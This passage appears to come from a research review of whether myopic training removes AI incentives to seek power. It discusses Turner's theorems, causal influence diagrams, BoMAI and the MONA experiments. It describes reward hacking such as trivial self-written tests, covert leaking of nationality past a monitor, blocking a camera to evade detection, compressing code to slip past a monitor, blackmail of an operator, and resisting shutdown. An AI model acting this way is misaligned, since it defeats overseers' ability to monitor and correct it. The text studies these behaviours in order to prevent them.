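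Counting how many shuffled versions of a reward function favor power-seeking has also been criticized. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates the claim that power would help an agent with many different goals from the claim that such agents are likely to pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

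Thorstad argues that the theorems show at most that agents will tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. This is partly a dispute about words, since Turner and his coauthors define power in terms of what an agent can achieve, so keeping options open counts as having power. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how strongly agents will seek power. They compare how many reward functions favor each choice, such as three rooms over one, and that count would be the same even if the agent gained very little from the choice.

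Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. The theorems count a carefully chosen reward function equally with each of its shuffled versions. They therefore show what could happen if designers used no judgement, which implies at most that designers should use some. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from cases such as the CoastRunners boat, not from counting reward functions. The objection is stronger against applying the theorems to approval, because a supervisor can judge each action separately.

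Thorstad also objects that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. This matters if the theorems are meant to predict what an advanced system would do, but it matters less if they are meant to show which behaviour a training method reinforces, because the simple model then describes the incentive and not the agent's mind. Thorstad himself distinguishes what training rewards from what a trained system optimises internally.

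He applies the same criticisms to an older model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015. An agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and adds up its utility over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. It will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever the resources would produce more utility elsewhere. It will also strip a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. As with the corridors, the incentive depends on the agent counting later steps. Resources from a region become available only at the next step, so an agent that counted only the current step would have no reason to collect them.

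Thorstad answers that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight. He also suggests that an agent could estimate the probability that people would not judge an act morally catastrophic, and then either multiply the act's utility by that probability or ignore acts whose probability is too low. Both uses of the probability resemble approval, but the parcel example shows that the second is more robust. If we replace "catastrophic" with "unacceptable" and assume a 5 per cent chance that people would accept the agent taking the key, multiplying reduces the key's value from 9 to 0.45, which is less than the value of the single parcel. But when the key turns out to be worth 100, the product is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, and the agent takes it. A rule that ignores acts with less than an even chance of acceptance excludes taking the key in both cases.

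The theorems also describe optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They stress that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. They also note that, by their definition, a person buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number.

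Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment that has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. One state leads to two outcomes, and half of the actions lead to each. Another state leads to three outcomes, but two of them each require a single specific action that no agent could find by trial and error. The second state has more power when power is measured by the best policy that exists, but the first has more for any agent that has to learn by trial and error. They therefore suggest an alternative measure, which uses the best policy the agent knows.

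In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a follow-up that drops the assumption of optimality. They show that decision procedures also tend to keep options open if they are retargetable, meaning that changing their settings can change which outcomes they steer towards. An agent trained on approval is retargetable if the supervisor's scores follow the outcomes, so that swapping the rewards of two rooms also swaps the approval for walking towards them, but not if the supervisor refuses the second corridor whatever is in the rooms. Dropping optimality makes the theorems apply to more agents, but whether they apply to a myopic one still depends on how its supervisor scores actions. Thorstad objects that both the original paper and the follow-up cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not the pursuit of power as such.

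In 2023, Turner disavowed the practical relevance of the original theorem. The algebra is still correct, and the second corridor still leads to the best room 3/4 of the time. But the theorem assumes the agent has found the best policy for its reward, and it doesn't establish whether training produces anything like such an agent. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed that question the same year for goals that agents learn in training.

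## Proofs that a limited horizon removes an incentive

Turner's theorems concern how many reward functions make gaining power optimal. Other proofs use a diagram of what affects what to determine whether an agent could raise its score by changing a particular thing, such as a user's opinions or next week's files. Two groups of researchers have used such diagrams to argue that an agent with a limited horizon has nothing to gain from certain kinds of power.

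### Paths from a decision to a reward

In a causal influence diagram, an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. One point is the agent's decision, others are utilities, the quantities it tries to maximise, and the rest are facts about the world. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. Analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make decisions, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of trained systems.

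One example is a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

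E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

The right-hand side is the expected utility of behaving as usual. The left-hand side is the expected utility when everything is as usual except that X takes the value it would have had after decision d. In the example, the system shows its usual posts to a user who holds the opinions they would have formed after reading different posts. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system can use the user's opinions as a tool for getting clicks.

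Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and utility values are. If there is a path, some values would create an incentive, but the real ones might not.

The path has to start at the decision because an agent can only use variables it can affect. An earlier version of the framework, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted an incentive wherever the agent would benefit from setting a variable at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this includes events the agent cannot feasibly bring about. For example, the recommender would benefit from choosing the opinions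 its user held before it showed them any posts, but no post can change those earlier opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on, for instance by estimating the clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this design is a special case of their method, with the reward from the environment removed.

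### What a myopic agent can gain from later states

Farquhar and colleagues compare the diagrams for ordinary and myopic training. In both, an action leads to a state, each state leads to the next until the episode ends, and each state produces a reward. In ordinary training, all the rewards are utilities. A path therefore runs from the action through every later state to a utility, and the agent can have an incentive to control any of those states and rewards.

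Myopic training scores each action only by its own reward and approval. Later states and rewards still occur, but in the causal diagram no arrow leads from them to this action's score. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent has control incentives over the state its action immediately brings about, the reward in that state and the approval, but over nothing later.

In the office example, ordinary training creates a path from requesting the administrator password, through being logged in, to the reward of 10 for repairing the file system. In myopic training, the path stops at the approval for the request. It still passes through the state in which the agent holds the password, because the request leads to that state and the supervisor is judging it. A myopic agent may therefore still have an incentive to gain power, but the theorem shows that this incentive has to come from the present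 reward or approval, not from what the agent does with the power later.

The theorem holds for any approval function as long as approval does not depend on later states, as the diagram assumes. If the supervisor waits to see how the episode turns out, as in semi-myopic feedback, the diagram needs arrows from later states to the approval, and the incentives return. The same thing happened in the loan task when the approval came from a frozen model's decision. Farquhar and colleagues note that this stopped the agent from coordinating with its future self but left it a reason to coordinate with the frozen model.

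Even if the diagram is correct, the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval. If we add the supervisor's beliefs to the diagram, they lie on the path between the state and the approval, so the agent can gain by making a bad action look good. Everitt and colleagues describe Stuart Russell's worry about AI systems manipulating their overseers as a worry about this kind of incentive. Myopic training removes only the incentive to influence the supervisor now to raise later scores, for example by winning their trust on Monday to get a budget approved on Friday.

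Farquhar and colleagues give an example of behaviour that the theorem does cover. An agent trained to make money using a computer discovers ransomware. A monitor scans outgoing code and penalises anything malicious. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code first so that the monitor misses it. Myopic training should not, even if the supervisor has never thought about compression, because compressing the code looks no more useful to the supervisor than leaving it alone. This requires compressing and sending to be separate steps. If one step includes both, avoiding the penalty raises that step's own reward, and myopic training reinforces the trick.

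### Why the theorem is consistent with Ngo's argument

According to this theorem, a myopic agent has no incentive to control later states. Yet the previous section showed that approval equal to Q* makes a myopic agent take the same actions as a nonmyopic one, including actions that gain power. The two results are compatible because an agent can tend to affect later states without having an incentive to control them.

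In the parcel example, a supervisor with perfect foresight gives taking the master key an approval of 9, because the agent can then deliver ten parcels. Suppose nine of the parcels vanish from the van after the supervisor has given this score. For a nonmyopic agent, the return for taking the key falls from 9 to 0.9, which is less than the 1 for delivering a single parcel. The myopic agent's score for taking the key stays at 9. Since changing the later state alone doesn't affect this score, the myopic agent has no incentive to control that state, by Everitt and colleagues' definition. It still takes the key, because the supervisor scored that action highest.

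Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their definition doesn't count side-effects, and every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way even if that variable doesn't influence any utility. The ten deliveries are such a side-effect for the myopic agent. The agent still took the master key, and its lack of an incentive to use the key is little reassurance to someone worried about who holds it.

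The difference matters when the supervisor can't see what an action is for. Suppose the agent can copy the key when it takes it, so that nobody can stop later deliveries by asking for the key back. If the supervisor doesn't notice the copying or see its point, it gives an approval of 9 whether or not the agent makes a copy. Myopic training then gives the agent no reason to prefer copying, and a small delay would count against it. Nonmyopic training reinforces copying whenever the copy protects enough later reward to outweigh the delay. The theorem therefore applies to power whose use the supervisor doesn't foresee, while Ngo's argument is about power that the supervisor foresees and approves of.

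Ngo's conversion of approval into reward also shows that a path in the diagram indicates only a possible incentive. A nonmyopic agent trained on converted rewards has a path through every later state, but the conversion cancels in advance whatever the agent could gain there, unless a later reward is larger than the designers expected. For a myopic agent, this cancellation isn't needed to remove the incentive, because the agent's diagram has no path through the delivery of later rewards.

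The diagrams have other limits. Everitt and colleagues analyse one decision at a time, and their results can't compare the strength of two incentives. Designers must also know the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues think this is often manageable, because much of the structure follows directly from the design of the agent and its objective. The design determines the arrow from a reward to a training update, but it determines less of what goes into a supervisor's judgement.

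### An agent in a sealed room

Physical walls can also keep later events from affecting the score. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of its rewards until the end of the current episode. It is myopic only in that it ignores rewards from later episodes, so it still has an incentive to plan ahead within an episode.

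BoMAI runs on a computer, disconnected from the outside world, in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The episode also has a time limit.

Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent is indifferent to power outside the room:

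1. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore can't help it to get more of the reward it is maximising.

In the causal diagram, no path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser that Christiano compared with his approval-directed agent, has no such limit. Cohen and colleagues expect it to take over the world if it can, remove anyone who might interfere, and give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime.

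The argument doesn't cover power inside the room. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the agent loses all the remaining rewards, so it has a reason to prevent this. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek power inside the room, and claim only that it doesn't seek power outside.

In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They speculate that BoMAI would do far better than any human, because people don't come close to learning everything their observations could teach them.

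### What BoMAI has to believe

The four steps describe how the room works, but BoMAI acts on what it has learned about the room. It keeps many possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans with the most probable one. If that model is wrong about where rewards come from, the agent may still have an incentive to influence the outside world.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the rewards are fixed when the door opens, but they are stored in computer memory, which somebody could change. An agent might model the reward as either the number the operator enters or the number the computer has stored. Both models fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second could try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude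 that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves "nicely". The same caution applies to the diagrams of Farquhar and colleagues.

The remedy is to give less initial weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use during the episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells make the starting weight ten billion times smaller. Between episodes, a model may use unlimited memory. An accurate model can therefore treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update it afterwards. But a model in which outside events change this episode's reward must use some of its ℓ cells to compute those events before it outputs the reward.

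Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model with the wrong sort of dependence on the outside world uses more of this memory than the true model does. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also penalises models for their number of internal states, because doubling the states is equivalent to adding a memory cell. It offers some evidence for the assumption from ten simple control problems on a public leaderboard. For each problem, it takes the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and compares the width of the network's widest layer with the number of variables describing the problem. Widths ranged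 from 8 to 24 units for problems with two to four variables, and reached 400 and 1,600 units for two problems with 24 variables.

Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". It is weak even as preliminary evidence, because the two problems with 24 variables are an easy and a hard version of the same walking task, so a fourfold difference in width has nothing to do with the number of variables. They propose a better test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. But even this would not cover every model the assumption has to exclude. By their definition, a model also counts as harmful if its predicted rewards don't correspond to anything recognisable in the real world, and it isn't obvious that such a model needs more memory than the true one.

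### Objections to the sealed room

Cohen and colleagues raise most of the other objections themselves. The guarantee applies only in the limit, so it doesn't limit how ambitious the agent can be in early episodes. They reply informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A mentor could demonstrate this. The reply is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

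The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the design of the room blocks only the known ways for information to escape. An agent that found another way could reach the outside world during an episode, and the second of the four steps would fail. BoMAI is also impossible to build, because it has to simulate the whole world alongside a huge number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can reuse its safety features in practical systems, after analysing them again.

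A more immediate worry is that BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the damage off afterwards. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That works if the operator recognises the threat and knows which actions would carry it out, but not if the operator leaves with a plan that looks good and intends to use it.

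Such a plan need not involve any ambition. BoMAI gets its reward for an answer that convinces the operator, who may not be able to tell whether it is correct. If BoMAI proposes a medical treatment that has terrible effects a year later, those are side-effects in Everitt and colleagues' sense. BoMAI gains nothing by causing or preventing them. Cohen and colleagues regard this kind of deception as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal. That seems reasonable for mistakes that people survive and can trace back to the advice.

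The room also limits what the agent can do. The office assistant could not email a supplier from inside it. The operator must reward each answer before anyone has tried it, so they must predict its consequences, as a supervisor who gives approval must. Ngo thought his objections applied least to systems that propose ideas and leave other people to act on them, and BoMAI is such a system.

### Reward hacks found by accident

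Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about incentives doesn't prove that myopic training prevents reward hacking over several steps. One obstacle is the three-step problem from the previous section, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. If the large final reward came from a bug, the one-step agent would reach the bug by accident and the two-step agent would miss it, so no one can prove in general that a shorter horizon always means less reward hacking.

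If the horizon is longer than one step but shorter than the episode, rewards beyond it can still influence the agent indirectly. Suppose an agent counts rewards for the present step and the next one. Its score for requesting the password then depends on what it will do at the next step, and it will choose that action partly for its effect on the reward one step later, which is beyond the original horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be more benign than optimising for the distant reward directly, but they say its effects are hard to predict.

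A myopic agent can also complete a multi-step reward hack without any incentive to control later states. If the setup steps happen to score well for some other reason, training reinforces them, and the agent then only needs to notice the last step when it becomes available. In the office example, a supervisor might approve the password request because the file system needs repair. Once the agent is logged in, editing the file of scores raises its score within a single step, so myopic training reinforces the edit.

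Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate planning, and think a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find and exploit long-term hacks in the real world without such planning. That is probably right when the setup is an odd action that a supervisor has no reason to approve, such as pushing a box in front of a camera. It is less convincing when the setup is getting a password, a budget or a master key. These have many uses, so a supervisor will often approve them for good reasons, and each one makes more hacks possible in a single step.

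## Experiments that vary how far ahead training looks

In a paper presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Farquhar and colleagues used three small tasks to test two things that proofs can't determine: how often a myopic agent will find a reward hack by accident, and how much useful work it will learn to do. In each task, the agent can set up a cheat at one step and gain reward from it at a later one.

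Their method, MONA, scores each action by its immediate reward plus the supervisor's approval. To use it with a standard training algorithm, the researchers let the agent finish an episode, split the record into single steps, and train on each step as though it were a whole episode. Ordinary training uses the whole record, so later scores also count towards earlier actions. Chatbot developers already do something similar when they collect ratings of single responses and train the model to get higher ratings. MONA can also use rewards from the environment and count them over more than one step.

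A designer who wants the agent to look further ahead chooses a horizon of M steps. The agent then maximises

(the environment's discounted rewards over the next M steps) + (the supervisor's approval of where that leaves the agent)

In the office example, an agent with a horizon of 1 requests the administrator password only if the supervisor approves of the request. With a horizon of 2, the result depends on whether the supervisor approves of the agent being logged in as administrator. With a horizon of 3, the sum includes the reward for repairing the file system, so with γ = 0.9 the request scores 8.1 whatever the supervisor thinks of it. Unlike a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards gradually, a horizon excludes all rewards after a certain step.

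### Writing tests, then code

In the programming task, the agent writes ten test cases for a problem and then writes code to pass them. The task represents work that nobody can check independently, such as research or complex software, where developers may have to rely on the model's own definition of success. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024.

A frozen copy of the same model scored the tests. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The code's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The total score weighted the test score a tenth as much as the code score.

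The agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial. If the function should count certain items in a list, the agent can test only that an empty list gives 0, then write code that always returns 0. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out the length penalty to show how each kind of training handles this cheat.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
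|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.695 |
| Trivial | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 |

Ordinary training reinforces trivial tests because their total score is higher by almost 0.4. Myopic training compares only the scores for the tests, so it reinforces thorough tests, which score 0.005 higher.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary training and with MONA, using ten random seeds, and ran the agents' code on hidden tests. With ordinary training, the agents learned to write trivial tests, which their code passed while scoring badly on the hidden ones. With MONA, the agents got lower scores in training but wrote better code. The researchers confirmed that both groups had tried the cheat, so lack of exposure does not explain why the myopic agents avoided it.

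Both groups also received the same feedback at each step. Scoring each step of a model's work is a common practice called process supervision, which some researchers have proposed as a way to prevent reward hacking. In this experiment, it didn't prevent reward hacking when the training algorithm added up the scores.

In the table, the result of myopic training depends on the sign of a 0.005 difference. Filan asked Lindner why a myopic agent wouldn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and the shortest to write. Lindner answered that if the rater scored only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would do equally well. Training would then favor neither, and he would expect the model to keep writing reasonable tests, as it did at the start. He thought that in practice the rater scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness,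 and he considered this the most likely reason for the result.

The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone, so nobody knows how much of the protection came from the rater. Lindner defended the rater as a realistic stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds it odd to see the same trivial case every time. That defence is fair for trivial tests but weaker for power-seeking, because a request for more access or a bigger budget often looks like good preparation.

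A myopic agent could still cheat within the second step, by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner said that this sometimes happened, though less often than with ordinary training. The researchers knew about this cheat and discouraged it in the usual way, with a penalty, in this case the length penalty of 0.002 points per character. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would lose the agent 0.8 points, most of what it could earn by passing every test. The same penalty probably made the two-step cheat more rewarding under ordinary training, because code that always returns 0 is very short.

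### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the loan task, the agent summarises an application and then makes a decision based on its summary. A monitor penalises summaries that mention or hint at the applicant's nationality. A correct decision scores 1 and an incorrect one −1. If the agent ignores nationality, its best strategy is to follow the applicant's cash flow, which points to the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and gives an average score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent that uses nationality can average 1.

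Over five runs of each kind, agents with ordinary training averaged more than 0.4 with almost no penalties, so information about nationality was getting past the monitor. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on an application. This greatly reduced the scores of the agents with ordinary training but did not affect those of the myopic agents, which averaged about 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues later found that in one experiment they had accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded agents for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same, which suggests that the agents did not need the penalty to learn to hide what they were doing. The reward for the final decision was enough to teach them to pass the information on, because ordinary training applied that reward to the summary as well. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training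 had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so it learned to pass the information on covertly more easily, even when mentioning it openly would have earned more reward.

The loan task is a good test of whether cutting off that credit stops the cheat, but it shows little about whether approval can teach an agent anything. The model could already write a usable summary. The only feedback on the summary was the monitor's penalty, which was nearly always close to zero, so myopic training had almost nothing to reinforce in the first step.

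The averages of 0.4 and 1 also explain why the cheat returned when the approval was the score of a frozen model's decision. A summary that leaked nationality could then earn up to 1 on average within a single step, while one that didn't could earn at most 0.4.

### A camera that ends the episode

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent is supposed to push only one box into the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other in undetected and then push in the first one as well.

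Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the intended behaviour puts one box in the hole in 8 steps, it earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, while a cheat that puts in two boxes in 20 steps earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. The step penalties total at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for the second box, so the cheat always earns more.

The researchers wrote a second reward function that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They calculated the best policy for this reward and used its values as the supervisor's approval. Blocking the camera is a detour that lowers approval by a few hundredths of a point. An agent with a horizon of 1 counts only this loss, so it goes straight to the hole. An agent with a horizon of 20 also counts the reward for the second box, so it blocks the camera. The method works even if the supervisor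 doesn't recognise blocking as sabotage, as long as the approval gives no credit for it.

Myopic training removes the agent's reason to disable the camera, but if the camera is already disabled, the agent still has a reason to take advantage. If a myopic agent somehow found itself with one box in the hole and the other at the edge, its last step, pushing the second box in, would earn an immediate reward of 1. Staying put would earn nothing, and by the supervisor's values the agent could lose only a little more from there, so on these numbers it would push.

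#### Longer horizons

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for every horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. The pattern was similar on larger grids.

They also built a version with four partly transparent boxes, in which the agent needs one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent cheated. This suggests that designers can safely use longer horizons when cheating requires a more elaborate scheme, but the researchers point out that designers won't know in advance how elaborate the easiest scheme is. This is a concern for power-seeking because an agent can gain something useful with a single request.

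These calculations find the best behaviour exactly, as did the simulations of power in mazes, so the researchers also trained neural networks by trial and error, three times with each method. Two of the three agents given ordinary training learned to block the camera, while training with MONA converged on the intended behaviour.

A further test began with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent had needed. The result in the programming task might have depended on what the model was inclined to try, but here myopic training removed a cheat that was already a fixed habit. However, the test used ideal approval, which no real supervisor would give.

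#### Worse approval

To simulate a supervisor with imperfect foresight, who sometimes misjudges how promising a position is, the researchers added random noise to the approval values. As the noise increased, the agent with a horizon of 1 performed the intended behaviour less reliably, and good results required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, at some horizons the agent still did the task well without cheating.

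A myopic agent is probably so sensitive to noise because one square nearer the goal is worth only about 0.01 more, for the one step it saves, while the typical error at the highest noise levels was 0.9 points. The agent will therefore head for any neighbouring square that the supervisor overrates, and may stay there. An agent with a longer horizon can plan for the real reward of 1 for filling the hole, which helps to correct the supervisor's mistakes, but it can also plan for the second box.

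As expected, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task without approval. But it was also less prone to cheat than an agent with very noisy approval, so bad approval can be worse for safety than none.

The noise in these experiments was random, so errors in different positions had no common cause. These conditions favour Turner's argument from many separate judgements. Testing Ngo's reply would require a supervisor who consistently overrates one kind of action, such as anything that keeps the episode going.

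### Later work on the method

Heath published a follow-up on Camera Dropbox in March 2026. His figures comparing ordinary training to MONA with ideal approval came from data the original researchers had released, and he did not repeat the neural-network training. He added approval that a program learns from examples.

| Training | Training steps | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
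| Ordinary | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | About 1 million | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% | Not reported |

The 91.5 per cent figure may overstate how reliably ordinary training produces the cheat. The original researchers displayed the run with the highest observed reward out of three, and one of the other two didn't cheat. If the released data come from the displayed run, the figure describes a single run that cheated, not the average result.

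The bottom row needs even more caution. At up to 50 steps per episode, 1,536 steps could be as few as 31 episodes, which is very little practice for a neural network. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. An agent that wanders for 50 steps without filling the hole loses 0.5, and this run's average true return was −0.363, so the agent probably spent most of its episodes wandering. The most helpful comparison would be ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that didn't produce cheating either, the zero in the bottom row would not be evidence about the effect of myopia.

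Heath tried several kinds of approval, horizons of 1 and 4, different amounts of example data and budgets of up to 3,072 steps. None of the runs with learned approval showed much cheating, and they usually failed at the task. He ran most settings only once. He also discloses using language models to write parts of the code and carry out some of the experiments.

A further problem is that he based his learned approval on examples of both intended and cheating behaviour, and a supervisor who can supply examples of a cheat already knows about it. MONA's main attraction is that it should work against cheats the supervisor can't recognise, and the two language-model tasks are better evidence on that point.

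Arditi and colleagues used a variant of the loan task and found that models rewarded for using nationality pass it on covertly even without a monitor. This supports the original finding about ordinary training, but it doesn't show whether myopic training prevents the cheat. Heath's study appears to be the only published follow-up that tests MONA itself, and it doesn't cover the programming or loan tasks. Those two experiments are harder to repeat because the original researchers could not share some proprietary details of their training procedure. Other work on reward hacking has concentrated on shorter tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may be more pronounced over longer tasks, where a model can exploit the reward through a series of intermediate actions, but it leaves testing this to future work.

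The experiments also don't show how common these cheats are, because Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks to produce multi-step reward hacking so that they could study it. In early versions of the programming task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods taught it safe behaviour. Another task, an auction with several agents, gave inconclusive results. The experiments therefore support a claim only about what happens when a model can gain more reward by cheating.

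### From reward hacking to power

All three tasks measure reward hacking, the gap between a high score and the behaviour the designers wanted. An agent that writes trivial tests can pass them more easily, and a leaked nationality helps it with one decision. Neither gives it much ability to pursue other goals, so neither is power in Turner's sense.

Blocking the camera comes closer to power-seeking. It disables the device that oversees the task and keeps the episode going when it would otherwise have ended, which leaves more positions open to the agent. This resembles an agent interfering with its monitors to avoid being switched off. The experiment shows that ordinary training can reinforce such interference when it increases reward, and that myopic training with good approval doesn't. This is the best direct evidence that myopic training removes an incentive to gain power, although it comes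 from a sixteen-square board on which the agent has nothing to accumulate.

But counting cheats is a poor way to measure power-seeking, even on this board. An agent that never pushes a box into the hole also keeps running for all 50 steps and may keep most of its options open, but the experiment counts it as a failure, not a cheat. By Turner's definition, Heath's best run may have kept more power than an agent that did the job and stopped.

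The tasks also leave out the case that Ngo describes, in which power is useful for the task and the supervisor can see that it is. In the programming task, the rater wasn't instructed to consider how the tests would affect the code. The monitor in the loan task checked only for nationality. The approval in Camera Dropbox did include a forecast of each position's value, but the intended behaviour never requires the agent to block the camera, so an accurate forecast gives blocking no credit. If the agent had to block the camera to do its job, for instance because the only route to the hole ran in front of it, the same approval calculation would favour blocking it, and a myopic agent would learn to do so.

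The frozen model in the loan task comes closest to Ngo's supervisor. The mechanism in that task would have been the same if the results had depended on a password.

The method does not prevent an agent from gaining power within a single step. In the programming task, a step could be up to 4,096 tokens long, which is enough for a script that turns off a log or copies a password. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step safely below the smallest size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They add that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how severe. Lindner told Filan that shorter steps give an agent fewer ways to trick its supervisor, and that over many steps it can move into situations people no longer understand, where they may trust the score more than their own judgement. For these reasons, he was significantly more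 worried about multi-step cheating in future systems.

Farquhar and colleagues do mention power among their reasons for developing MONA. They think it is probably unnecessary for current systems, whose developers can watch for reward hacking and correct it. They expect that approach to stop working once people can't tell that something has gone wrong, or once an agent has reasons to resist being switched off and replaced. None of the three tasks includes an agent that resists correction, so the experiments don't test MONA in the situation where it would be needed.

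No published study appears to have varied the training horizon and measured power-seeking directly. Knox and Stone varied the discount factor but measured whether robots reached a goal. The maze simulations measured power at different discount factors without training any agents.

A modest extension of Camera Dropbox could fill the gap. Researchers could add a master key that opens several rooms, only one of which the task requires, and train agents with short and long horizons. They would record how often agents take the key and how many rooms they could then enter. One supervisor would score every action, including taking the key, by how much it helps with the task. A second would do the same, except that it would always give taking the key a low score. If Ngo's argument is right, agents trained by the first supervisor would take the key at every horizon. Shah's argument would gain support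 if short-horizon agents trained by the second supervisor left the key alone and still did most of the task. Researchers could also add keys whose use the supervisors don't foresee, to test whether a longer horizon leads agents to collect power that nobody approved.

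## Whether myopically trained systems come to pursue long-term goals

In their 2020 exchange, Ngo, Shah and Demski agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce myopic cognition. If approval equals Q*, the expected return from taking an action and then acting optimally, an agent that predicts approval well has to plan as far ahead as one trained nonmyopically.

An agent can plan ahead without caring about what happens in the future. The office agent might consider the consequences of requesting the password only to predict the supervisor's score, or it might want the file system to be tidy next month. Both kinds of agent would request the password and get the same score, so the score does not lead training to favour either one. If somebody came to switch them off, the first would have nothing to lose after its current score, but the second would have a reason to resist, because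 its replacement might not keep the files tidy.

One participant in the exchange asked Hubinger what in myopic training would favour a model that tries to imitate the supervisor at each step over one that pursues the supervisor's goal, if the supervisor has one.

### Why Hubinger cares more about cognition

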